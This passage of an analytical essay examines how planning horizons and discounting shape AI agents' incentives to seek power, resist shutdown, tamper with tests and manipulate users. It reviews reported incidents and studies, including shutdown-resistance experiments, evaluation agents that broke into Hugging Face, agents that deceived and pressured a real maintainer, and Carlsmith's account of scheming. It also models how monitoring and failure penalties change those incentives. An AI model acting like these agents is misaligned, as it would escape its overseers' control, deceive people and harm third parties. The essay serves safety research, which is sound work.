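| 10 | 8 | 21 | 89 | 229 |
| 100 | 9 | 43 | 98 | 458 |

Discounting gives less protection than a deadline when the gain from acquiring power is large. An agent with a ten-step deadline never spends ten steps acquiring power, but an agent with γ = 0.9 will spend up to 43 steps on a hundredfold gain and up to 131 on a millionfold one. In the cases of near-absolute power that Tarsney has in mind, the gain is very large if the agent's goal can make use of that much power.

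The discounting formula is a special case of a more general rule. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares decisions about waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, and concludes that one should wait while the reward grows faster than one discounts it. The rule also determines how long an agent keeps acquiring power. If its output per step grows in proportion to the time it has spent acquiring power, an agent with γ = 0.9 stops after about 10 steps and one with γ = 0.99 after about 100. If power instead compounds at a constant rate above the discount rate (about 11 per cent per step at γ = 0.9), there is no best time to stop. *Treating the Future Equally* finds a similar pattern in a simple economic model with finite horizons, where planning further ahead leads to more capital and less consumption at each moment.

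This calculation leaves out everything else the agent cares about. An agent with scruples like those that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank might turn down power that would return many times the resources needed to acquire it.

### When the attempt can fail

Suppose the attempt succeeds with probability p and the agent earns nothing after a failure. The expected gain is then pm instead of m, and the conditions become H > pmk/(pm−1) and pmγᵏ > 1. A one-in-five chance of a tenfold gain is worth as much as a certain doubling. An even chance of doubling is not worth attempting at any horizon, because pm is only 1.

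That last result depends on failure being final. If a failed attempt returns the agent to earning 1 per step, the effective multiplier is 1 + p(m−1), which is always greater than 1. An agent with an even chance of doubling its earnings per step then gains by trying if its horizon is more than three times the acquisition time. A long-horizon agent's incentive to seek power therefore depends heavily on whether overseers shut it down permanently after a failed attempt or let it continue.

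The risk that overseers catch the agent while it is acquiring power also acts as extra discounting, just as the risk of a breakdown does. If overseers have a 10 per cent chance of permanently stopping the agent at each step of acquisition, an agent with γ = 0.99 in effect discounts at 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 during that phase. It will then spend at most 6 steps on a doubling, down from 68. Good monitoring can therefore have much of the effect of a short horizon.

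A short horizon can also make the risk of shutdown a weaker deterrent, because the agent has less to lose. Suppose a risky shortcut brings a single reward of 20 but carries an even chance of immediate shutdown. On average, the agent loses half of its remaining rewards by taking it, so if it earns 1 per step, the shortcut is worthwhile only when fewer than 40 steps remain. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds that agents that must survive on a limited budget seek risk at short horizons and become neutral or averse to it as the horizon grows. In one example, the agent stops choosing the risky action somewhere between horizons of 100 and 200 steps. The effect of a longer horizon therefore depends on whether the gain from a gamble accumulates over time or arrives all at once.

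### A fixed horizon and a faster agent

In both formulas the horizon matters only in relation to k and m, so no horizon is short in itself.

Suppose an agent cares only about the next 24 hours and would need 20 hours to double its output. It would break even only after 40 hours, so it works on its task instead of acquiring power. A later version with the same goal and horizon needs only 10 hours to double its output. It would break even after 20 hours, so acquiring power would let it produce more within its 24-hour horizon.

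The more familiar way to cross the threshold is for the agent's horizon to lengthen. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) simulates an agent whose effective horizon grows with time. At first the agent is too short-sighted to pursue a delayed reward, but later it starts to collect it. A rise in capability can have the same effect without changing what the agent cares about, so an audit of its goals would not detect the change.

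A more capable agent is probably also more likely to succeed. If failure ends everything, an agent with a 30 per cent chance of tripling its output should never try, since pm is 0.9. At an 80 per cent chance, pm is 2.4 and the attempt is worthwhile over any horizon longer than about 1.7 times the acquisition time. But an agent that becomes better at its task unaided may have less to gain, since m is the ratio of output with the extra power to output without it.

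Whether designers set the horizon in clock time or in steps also matters. A faster agent can take more steps before a deadline set in clock time. If the horizon is a fixed number of steps, a faster agent reaches it in less clock time, while deliveries and hiring take as long as before. A limit in steps therefore gives some protection against faster agents, but it doesn't protect against an agent that learns to acquire the same power in fewer steps.

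This makes past restraint hard to interpret. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that slower growth of a reward can't be distinguished from faster discounting by observing behavior. An agent that has never sought power may be short-sighted, or it may have been too slow for power to be worth seeking. In the second case, we can infer little from its restraint about how a more capable successor would behave.

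### Deadlines that recede

The finite-horizon formula assumes a fixed deadline. In some designs, the agent instead looks a set number of steps ahead each time it acts. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, defines an agent that plans only N steps ahead but keeps acting indefinitely. He notes that the agent will never start a plan to create capabilities that pay off only after more than N steps, which should make it easier for people to oversee.

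Holtman is right about any single plan, but a chain of short investments can last much longer than N steps. Suppose each step of acquiring power raises the agent's output per step by 30 per cent, and the agent looks ten steps ahead. Working for all ten steps yields 10 units of output. The best plan is to acquire power for six steps and work for four, which yields about 19.3. An agent with a fixed deadline carries out this plan, but an agent with a receding deadline still has ten steps ahead of it after the first step. Every output is now 30 per cent higher, so the same plan is still best, and the agent keeps acquiring power and never starts work. Its power grows for as long as the opportunity lasts, even though it never considers anything more than ten steps ahead.

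*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) illustrates the underlying problem with an agent that always looks two steps ahead. The agent moves right, intending to move up next for a reward of 2/3, but then finds that moving right again looks better. An agent with a fixed lifetime does not change its mind in this way. Inconsistency can also keep an agent from investing. One agent in the 2017 simulations used hyperbolic discounting, which is steep over short delays and shallower over long ones. At every step it planned to take an immediate reward once more and then leave for a better one, so it never left.

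A designer could combine the planning limit with another of Holtman's safeguards, an interlock that stops an agent when the utility it projects for itself exceeds a set maximum. Holtman treats projected utility as a measure of power, whether the power comes from intelligence or resources. In the example above, the interlock would eventually stop the agent, whereas the ten-step limit alone lets the growth continue.

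### Influence over a person's preferences

An AI system can sometimes earn more reward by changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies how the incentive to do this depends on the planning horizon. In its model, a person's reward function depends on their cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can alter that state. A policy influences the person if their reward function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. There is an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person, even as a side effect.

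In Carroll and colleagues' main example, the system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal if the system then does nothing. Normally he rates the system doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy content at −100, but once he is a conspiracy theorist, he rates the content at 100. The system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each given from his state of mind at the time. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise total engagement have roughly this objective.

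| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influence pays from the third step. This is the break-even calculation with a larger initial cost: the system gives up 110 in the first step, compared with doing nothing, and gains 90 in each later one. If it discounted an endless future instead, influence would pay at any γ above 0.55. (One of the paper's appendix tables lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, but the rewards contradict that for the first two.)

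Their theorem 1 generalises the example to a class of environments with two reward functions, certain outcomes and a change of mind that the person cannot reverse. It compares the best long-run average rating after the change with the best average without it. If the average after the change is higher by any fixed margin, every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough. This is because reaching the point of influence loses a limited amount of reward, while the benefit keeps growing with the horizon. Likewise, in the break-even formula, any m above 1 eventually makes up for that loss. The theorem does not give the horizon at which this happens, and strictly it doesn't cover Bob, who can change back.

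Clickbait follows the opposite pattern. It gets a higher immediate rating than news but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later ratings. A system that plans one step ahead always serves clickbait to a user who still trusts it. One that plans further ahead, and replans at every step, serves news. But if the horizon is a fixed episode, clickbait is still optimal at the last step, because the disillusionment comes after the deadline. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its test succeeded.

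### Why no horizon removes every incentive

In these examples, shortening the horizon removes the incentive to convert Bob but creates the incentive to serve clickbait. A horizon of one step is the shortest that makes sense, so a designer cannot eliminate clickbait by shortening it further. Lengthening it may make other kinds of influence worthwhile, such as encouraging addiction, which takes several steps to set up. Carroll and colleagues present addiction as a hypothetical and leave open whether real recommender systems discover such strategies.

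Even a single kind of influence can become optimal and then stop being optimal as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. Influence is impossible at a horizon of 1, possible but suboptimal at 2 to 5, optimal from 6 to 15, and suboptimal again from 16 onwards. In another example, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one. The paper considers such repeated switching very unlikely in practice. But a system with many ways to influence people will still have many different thresholds, and there may be no single horizon at which every kind of influence is suboptimal.

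A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. A recommender may choose one video at a time, but base each choice on a prediction of how long the user will keep watching during the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers repeatedly retrain the predictor on data from the latest version, and its estimates are accurate enough, the system converges on the best policy for the whole session. Its choices are formally myopic, but the relevant horizon is the longest one in the metric it predicts.

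Influence in this sense overlaps with power but isn't the same thing. A person's trust, or willingness to follow advice, would help a system with a wide range of goals, so gaining it counts as acquiring power. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist raises one score and would be of little use to a system with a different goal. Clickbait uses up trust, so if anything it reduces the system's power. Carroll and colleagues' conclusion therefore doesn't directly apply to power-seeking. Their examples show that a system with a one-step horizon can still have a reason to do harm when the harmful act is rewarded immediately. But an agent that seeks power only as a means needs at least one step to get it and another to use it, so a one-step horizon removes its reason to seek power.

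## Short-horizon goals that still reward power

Two steps is a very short horizon, and almost any useful task takes longer. An agent whose goal ends within the hour may still have a reason to take or keep power, because real tasks often violate the assumptions behind the break-even calculation. The calculation assumes that the agent has to acquire power first, that spending time on this reduces its reward, and that it can earn reward only by doing its task.

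### Keeping power the agent already has

A running agent already has the most basic kind of power. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, argue that under nearly every definition a power-seeking agent will avoid shutdown, because an agent that cannot act has no power. Keeping this power is often much easier than acquiring more.

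Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step over ten steps, and its operator will switch it off after the fifth. It gets 5 in total if it complies and 9 if it spends one step preventing the shutdown. Resisting increases its total reward whenever the part of the horizon after the shutdown is longer than the time it takes to resist. This holds even if resisting doesn't make the agent more productive, because it would get nothing after being switched off. If the agent has a discount factor instead of a deadline and can wait until the last moment to resist, resisting is worthwhile only if it takes less time than the half-life of the agent's discounting. The same limit applies to spending time on doubling its output.

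The simplest way to block this is to schedule the shutdown for after the task, when it can no longer interfere with the agent's goal. Another is to put the off switch out of the agent's reach. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a language model only produces output, which becomes an action when the program running the model carries it out. Whether people can halt the system therefore depends partly on what that program is allowed to do and who controls its permissions.

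A designer could also reward the agent for shutting down. If the agent would otherwise receive a reward of 1 per step indefinitely for its work, the shutdown reward has to exceed its effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), so a short-sighted agent needs only a small reward to comply. Gunter and colleagues likewise mention a high discount rate as one reason why an objective might favour shutdown. But an agent offered a large enough reward will shut itself down at once and do no work. If it receives the reward only when someone asks it to stop, it gains by provoking the request.

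In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that generalizes this difficulty. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if it stays on will prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, and one that prefers what it expects after shutdown will press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad responds by distinguishing what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers given a request. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when he asks. An agent that reliably preferred to stop once asked would comply however far ahead it planned.

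An agent's tendency to shut down quickly can be fragile. Gunter and colleagues consider an environment in which every policy within a certain distance of optimal reaches shutdown in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, policies within half that distance of optimal reach it in fewer than N+1 steps on average. The proof doesn't cover policies that "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but from which the agent can return. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state.

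### A better chance before the deadline

In grab-or-build, the agent loses a step of reward for every step it spends building, but many tasks have no such penalty. An agent that has to fix a bug by five o'clock may get no extra credit for fixing it by four. If the repair takes twenty minutes and the agent has an hour, it can spend the other forty minutes getting into a second database, even if this raises its chance of success only from 95 to 96 per cent.

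The break-even calculation also roughly applies when time is tight. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of success at each of ten steps succeeds about 40 per cent of the time. If it spends three steps getting access that doubles its chance per step, it succeeds about 52 per cent of the time. But if the task is impossible without extra access, the agent should be willing to spend nine of its ten steps getting access that gives it a 1 per cent chance in the last one. Power is therefore worth seeking for such a task even when the horizon barely leaves time to use it.

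A shorter deadline blocks only kinds of power that take longer than the deadline to acquire. Designers can instead penalize the agent for the resources it uses, or enforce limits on its access. They might also let it stop once it is, say, 90 per cent sure of success, but this doesn't help if it cannot reach 90 per cent within its limits. In that case, they could give it an alternative by rewarding it for correctly reporting that the task is impossible.

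### Reaching the score directly

Training and testing procedures usually reward a score that approximates success at the task, and an agent that pursues the score may find a quicker way to raise it than doing the task. An agent told to fix a program until it passes a set of tests can rewrite the tests instead. As with clickbait, the reward comes immediately, so even an agent with a very short planning horizon has an incentive to do this.

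Shortening the horizon can strengthen the incentive to tamper. Suppose an honest repair takes ten steps and rewriting the tests takes two. An agent with a horizon of twenty steps can earn the full reward either way, so a small penalty for tampering is enough to make it prefer the honest repair. An agent with a horizon of five steps can earn the reward only by tampering, so the penalty has to exceed the whole reward to deter it.

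Tampering with one set of tests is cheating, but it hardly counts as acquiring power, since it helps with only one task. Gaining control over a system that marks many different tasks does count, because it would help with all of them. To block both, designers can mark the work on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach and also have a person inspect it.

### Power that outlasts its purpose

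An agent can also leave behind power it no longer needs. Suppose an agent with ten minutes to produce a sales report creates an administrator account to read one locked table. Once it has delivered the report, it may care about nothing else, but the account still exists and anyone who finds it can use it. A short horizon gives the agent no reason to delete the account, because deleting it takes time and doesn't help the agent finish the report before the deadline.

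Over a series of runs, such leftovers can add up to more power than any one agent would have had time to acquire. If each agent leaves an account or a set of notes that saves the next one ten minutes, later agents start with a large advantage that nobody planned. Permissions that expire with the task would prevent this whatever the agent's motives are, as would wiping the machine between runs.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

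In 2025 the AI safety group Palisade Research tested whether language models would let a shutdown interrupt a short task. The models had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting each new problem with a command. Partway through, they received a message that the next request would trigger a script to shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

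In Thorstad's summary of results for thirteen models, the three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the user's instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when also told to comply even if this interfered with the task, and 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over everything else. *The Law of Stop* quotes Palisade's finding that most models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions.

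Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* and reached a milder conclusion. They ran Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions of the test and counted how often it complied immediately.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
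| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The measure counted anything other than requesting the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit answers early, so the 7 per cent in the first row doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. In the second version, whenever Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or at least saving its progress. The researchers concluded that it was unsure which of two instructions took priority. They see the result as evidence that unclear instructions create a risk of accidents, and as little evidence that models value their own survival.

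Their clear instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in more than 500 runs each. Palisade's own clarified wording worked less well, even in Google DeepMind's version of the test. The successful wording both gave shutdown precedence and told the model to keep requesting problems, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. The success of a clear instruction also doesn't mean that the original was hopelessly ambiguous. For example, a person who agrees to hand over their pen if asked during a quiz would not usually think of hiding it.

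The last row is the most informative about horizons. It uses the original, unclarified instructions but moves the shutdown to after the task, and all three models then complied every time. We would expect this from an agent that wants to keep running only until it has submitted its answers. An agent with a general wish to survive would lose just as much from the later shutdown. So a goal that ends with a few maths problems is enough to explain the resistance.

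The result doesn't rule out longer-term goals, because the models may not have believed the threat. When Gemini was given no warning and failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility in a third of runs that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With a warning, there were fewer failures, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89 per cent of them. The researchers also varied the instructions and the moment of shutdown, but not how much work remained.

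A reader commented that the team had missed the point, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is already following the logic of instrumental convergence, and clear instructions only override that logic in one case. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow instrumental convergence, where a model resists shutdown because it would stop the particular task it is doing, from general instrumental convergence, where training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. He thought the narrow kind explained the results. The commenter answered that the two kinds were the same reasoning, and that a model needed only to think harder to extend it to other goals and situations, including disempowering people.

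A model taking a maths test wouldn't need a survival instinct to end up disempowering people, but thinking harder wouldn't be enough to lead it there. If it cared only about submitting its answers, it would also need a goal with a longer horizon, or a very fast way to gain power that helped with the answers.

Thorstad adds that the models in Palisade's test were not about to cause serious harm, and that one should be careful about generalising from a single task. He also notes that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to test more widely by inserting a shutdown request, and a check on whether the agent complied, into recordings of agents working on existing benchmarks. When agents did not comply, their stated reasons again included prioritising the task.

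### Agents that left an evaluation to learn about its scoring

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder at first reported, based on OpenAI's account, that they did this to steal solutions to a benchmark. In August, after six days at OpenAI's offices, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a more detailed account of the agents' motives. That account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

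OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone on one task, in one specified way. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve that way. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Most were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

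METR had AI agents sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
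| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason seemed to be to understand how the scoring worked. METR didn't check this sorting in detail, so the exact numbers may be wrong. The agents wrongly believed that a check would disqualify the answers they had already obtained by a forbidden route. OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have scored full marks without attacking anyone.

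This looks like cheating on the score, but it also involved seeking power in the sense used here. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample sought credentials or infrastructure that would be useful for many tasks, and some joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help, in case it turned up something useful. Cheating may require access, which then makes further cheating easier.

The agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task, and METR found none that had concluded it was an intended part, so confusion about what was permitted explains little of their behavior. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope but that it should continue because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. At least one agent declined to join on ethical grounds. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

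The agents first took control of a Hugging Face server about thirty hours after the first of them found working credentials. Many agents had enough budget to run for several days, so they had time both to acquire this access and to use it. They came nowhere near the large-scale power-seeking that Carlsmith expects to take patience, but they gained serious unauthorised access to another company within the length of a single evaluation. The access did not help them. Hugging Face's systems contained nothing that let them fool the scorer, and many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine.

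Some agents also ran experiments whose results they would never see. These experiments risked failing their own task, and were meant to send information to other agents after their own run had ended. One agent wrote that this would not benefit it but would be altruistic. Others reasoned that their own chances of success were already close to zero, so they had little to lose. Another abandoned a similar experiment minutes before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

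This makes it hard to treat the end of each agent's run as the end of its planning horizon. At least some agents gave weight to what happened afterwards, although perhaps only to what happened to other agents in the same evaluation over the next few days. They may also have been following instructions, since other agents were sending them assignments and one researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and its findings can't settle whether these models have longer-term goals.

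The work also outlasted the agents that did it. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with a much larger budget. The newer agent then coordinated hundreds of others. A project can therefore continue longer than any of its participants if each leaves something the next can use.

### 122 attempts at a security challenge

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found similar behaviour on a smaller scale later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. The models had internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

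In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

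AISI attributes the behaviour to persistent pursuit of the task. Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone, but deception was one of the routes they found. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. A goal scored by success most favours seeking extra access in this situation. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went outside the task, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation.

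Confusion is a more plausible factor here than in the Hugging Face attack. AISI had deliberately provided internet access and had not specifically prohibited deceiving people or using the access in this way. It also isn't sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. An agent that thinks everything around it is simulated may be willing to do things it would otherwise avoid.

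Some of the power in this case also outlasted its purpose. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing accounts and other things it had set up, and later agents found and used them. AISI doesn't say whether the first agent cared what happened after its run, but the later agents benefited either way. GitHub, where this took place, had to help remove what remained.

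In these runs, agents sought help and influence outside a task that had a definite end, but we can't tell from them how common this is in ordinary work. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) places the case in a growing series of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, where the task is to break into something. Agents doing ordinary work, such as reconciling invoices, have less reason to think of hacking.

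### Telling the explanations apart

Some of these explanations are compatible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on the score and sought power to do so, and their persistence helps explain why they didn't give up on impossible tasks. Confusion about permission competes more with the other explanations, because it suggests that clearer instructions would solve the problem. Clearer instructions did solve it for Gemini in the maths test, but the ExploitGym instructions were already clear about the permitted route, and the agents put great effort into getting round them.

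A more direct test of the role of horizons would vary only how much time the agent has left, keeping the task and tools the same. Agents that want access only to finish their task should stop seeking it once they have too little time to use it. Any that keep seeking it after that point either value access for its own sake or care about what happens after their time runs out.

The ExploitGym runs contain a rough version of this comparison. Agents near the end of their budgets were among those most willing to risk their own task for information that only others could use. But coordinating agents had recruited them because they had so little time left, and sometimes pressed them hard to agree.

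## Whether training on short episodes produces short-sighted agents

Developers of modern AI systems choose a training procedure that reinforces some behaviour and discourages the rest, but they don't directly set the goals or planning horizon that result. A developer who wants a short-sighted agent might therefore train it on short episodes, reward it only for what happens within ten minutes, and hope that it learns to care only about what happens in that time.

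Rewards depend only on behaviour within the episode, and goals with very different time horizons can produce the same behaviour there. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines a model whose developers reward it for the gold coins it collects in a ten-minute window. The model might learn the goal of getting as many coins as possible in those ten minutes, or over all time. If nothing it does in one window affects the next, either goal leads it to collect coins as fast as it can, and it earns the same reward. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the model can give up coins now for more coins after the window closes.

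Discount factors raise the same difficulty. In grab-or-build, every agent with γ above 1/2 builds. If developers train an agent on that choice alone, they can't tell whether its γ is 0.6 or 0.999. An agent with γ = 0.6 gives a reward ten steps away less than one per cent of its full weight, while an agent with γ = 0.999 gives it 99 per cent.

Carlsmith also points to human evolution. Natural selection has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have favoured anyone for their effect on the world a trillion years from now, yet some people try to influence the very distant future. This is evidence that a goal can extend over a much longer period than the process that produced it, but not that goals usually do.

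### Where an episode really ends

The length of a training episode also isn't obvious. Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is a unit that seems natural to the developers, such as a game of chess or a conversation with one user, after which they give a reward. The "incentivized episode" is the span over which training actually penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. A consequence falls within that span only if it happens and then affects an update to the model. Training that runs from 1 January to 1 July therefore can't have an incentivized episode longer than six months, but it can easily have one longer than one game or conversation.

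Language models, for example, first learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the usual architecture, a model can reuse the computation it does at one token when it predicts later ones. Training therefore also rewards it for preparing ahead, even though it would be natural to call each prediction an episode.

Developers can unintentionally lengthen an episode. Suppose they score a business plan when the model writes it, then correct the score six months later, once they know how the business did. Correcting the score is a sensible way to teach planning, but it adds six months to the incentivized episode. Carlsmith warns that a model trained this way might come to care about the score stored in a database and want to prevent anyone from ever editing it. It would then have a reason to hold on to power indefinitely.

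Selection among several models can have a similar effect. In another of Carlsmith's examples, developers train a thousand agents on a hundred games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrifices early games to do better in the last one has an advantage, even if training within each game doesn't reward looking beyond that game.

### Learners that cooperated with their later selves

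Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this kind of selection on very simple learners. They were concerned that a learning system might make its own task easier by changing the source of its data. A news recommender, for instance, could improve its accuracy by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. A learner that optimizes only for the present step gains nothing by doing this, because the change helps only later. They asked whether making a learner nominally myopic was enough to keep it from acting on such incentives.

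In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step, so an agent with γ above 1/2 does better by cooperating, just as it does better by building in grab-or-build. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which should make the agent defect every time. Agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it, almost always learned to defect.

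The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best and randomly adjusts settings such as how fast each one learns. With large populations, the supposedly myopic agents often cooperated, and shorter intervals between replacements made this more likely.

This happened even when the interval was a single step, so the outer loop didn't need to add up rewards over time. Krueger and colleagues argue that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it is already collecting the benefit. A habitual cooperator gets 0 and a habitual defector gets −1/2. Defecting is still better at any given step, but the outer loop compares whole agents and copies the ones that cooperate. When they used REINFORCE for the outer loop instead, cooperation appeared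 only if the loop added up rewards over more than one step. A longer horizon in the outer loop is therefore a separate way to produce cooperation.

Some agents cooperated even without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action brings. With γ = 0, three of five Q-learning runs settled into cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, as did two of five in another set that Carlsmith reprints. The agent's estimate for cooperating comes mostly from periods when it was already cooperating, and its estimate for defecting from periods when it was already defecting, so cooperating can look about as good as defecting.

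In a second test, learners had to predict two random numbers that both average zero. The best prediction for the current step is zero for each, but predicting more than 0.5 for the first number makes the second perfectly predictable at the next step. Ordinary training led learners to predict zero for the first number, while population-based training pushed that prediction upwards, even though this made it less accurate.

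Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in 20 pairs of runs, with the outer loop in one run of each pair and not in the other. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. In less accurate ones, the outer loop caused less change than ordinary training, so testing only those would have been falsely reassuring.

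The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment, so when a learner invests in one copy, the next learner to arrive there gets the benefit. In the two small tests, this made agents behave much like ordinary myopic learners, except that they still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time with a small population and very short intervals. Context swapping didn't work in the recommender simulation.

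These experiments show that a developer can set γ to 0 and still get behaviour that gives up reward now for reward later. They don't show a system coming to care about the future, because the game-playing agents trained with REINFORCE had only a single adjustable number, their tendency to defect, and nothing one could reasonably call a goal. Carlsmith draws a similar lesson, that one has to examine the details of a training process, and preferably test it, before relying on its supposed horizon. He also thinks that outer loops may put much weaker pressure on a model than the main training does. For example, researchers who try several algorithms and keep the best act as a sort of outer loop, but he considers that pressure too weak to matter much.

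### How a goal could outgrow the episode

Even if the developers have measured the incentivized episode correctly, a model could end up with a beyond-episode goal. Carlsmith describes three ways this could happen, which differ in whether the goal comes before or after the model understands that it is in training.

A model might learn early on to want gold coins over all time, because this scored as well in training as wanting them for ten minutes. Once it understood its situation, it might realise that scoring well would protect this goal from further training. Alternatively, a model that already understands its situation might develop a long-term goal for unrelated reasons. For example, an AI scientist might become curious about the whole universe. Or training might lengthen a short-term goal because a model with long-term ambitions would have a reason to score well. Carlsmith calls a model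 a schemer if it scores well as part of a plan to gain power later.

One reason to expect long-term goals is that a time limit is an extra detail for the model to learn. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn the goal of solving it, and keep that goal after the five minutes are up. Any limit it does learn during training may be measured in tokens or clicks instead of time. A limit of a hundred clicks could last a minute or a month, depending on how long the user waits between replies.

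On the other hand, training never directly rewards concern for what happens after the episode, and it penalises that concern whenever it lowers the model's score. Carlsmith's maths model might spend its five minutes writing a passionate public letter asking others to work on the problem, because that seemed more likely to get it solved eventually. The low score it received would discourage the behaviour. Developers can also create such temptations deliberately, by offering a model more coins later in exchange for coins now and training it to refuse.

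This works best before the model understands that it is in training. Once it understands this, a model that wants coins over all time might turn down the offer because it recognises the test, and its developers would wrongly conclude they had fixed the problem. So it matters whether developers can tell when a model reaches that understanding.

Carlsmith is more doubtful that training would make a goal longer-term because doing so improves the score. The standard method, gradient descent, makes many tiny changes, each of which has to improve the score slightly. Making a curious model slightly more patient wouldn't give it a reason to scheme if its first chance to escape were still years away. He compares this to trying to turn a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the far future by making tiny adjustments to his brain. He doesn't rule it out, because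 intuitions about what small changes can achieve in a network with a vast number of parameters are unreliable.

A goal that extends beyond the training episode can still be too short-term to be dangerous. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model trained on ten-minute episodes wants gold coins over the next six months but couldn't escape human control for at least a year, so it has no reason to plan an escape. Faster AI progress could change this by creating an opportunity to escape within the six months. Carlsmith sees no strong reason to expect models to be indifferent to *when* things happen, though many discussions of scheming assume they will be.

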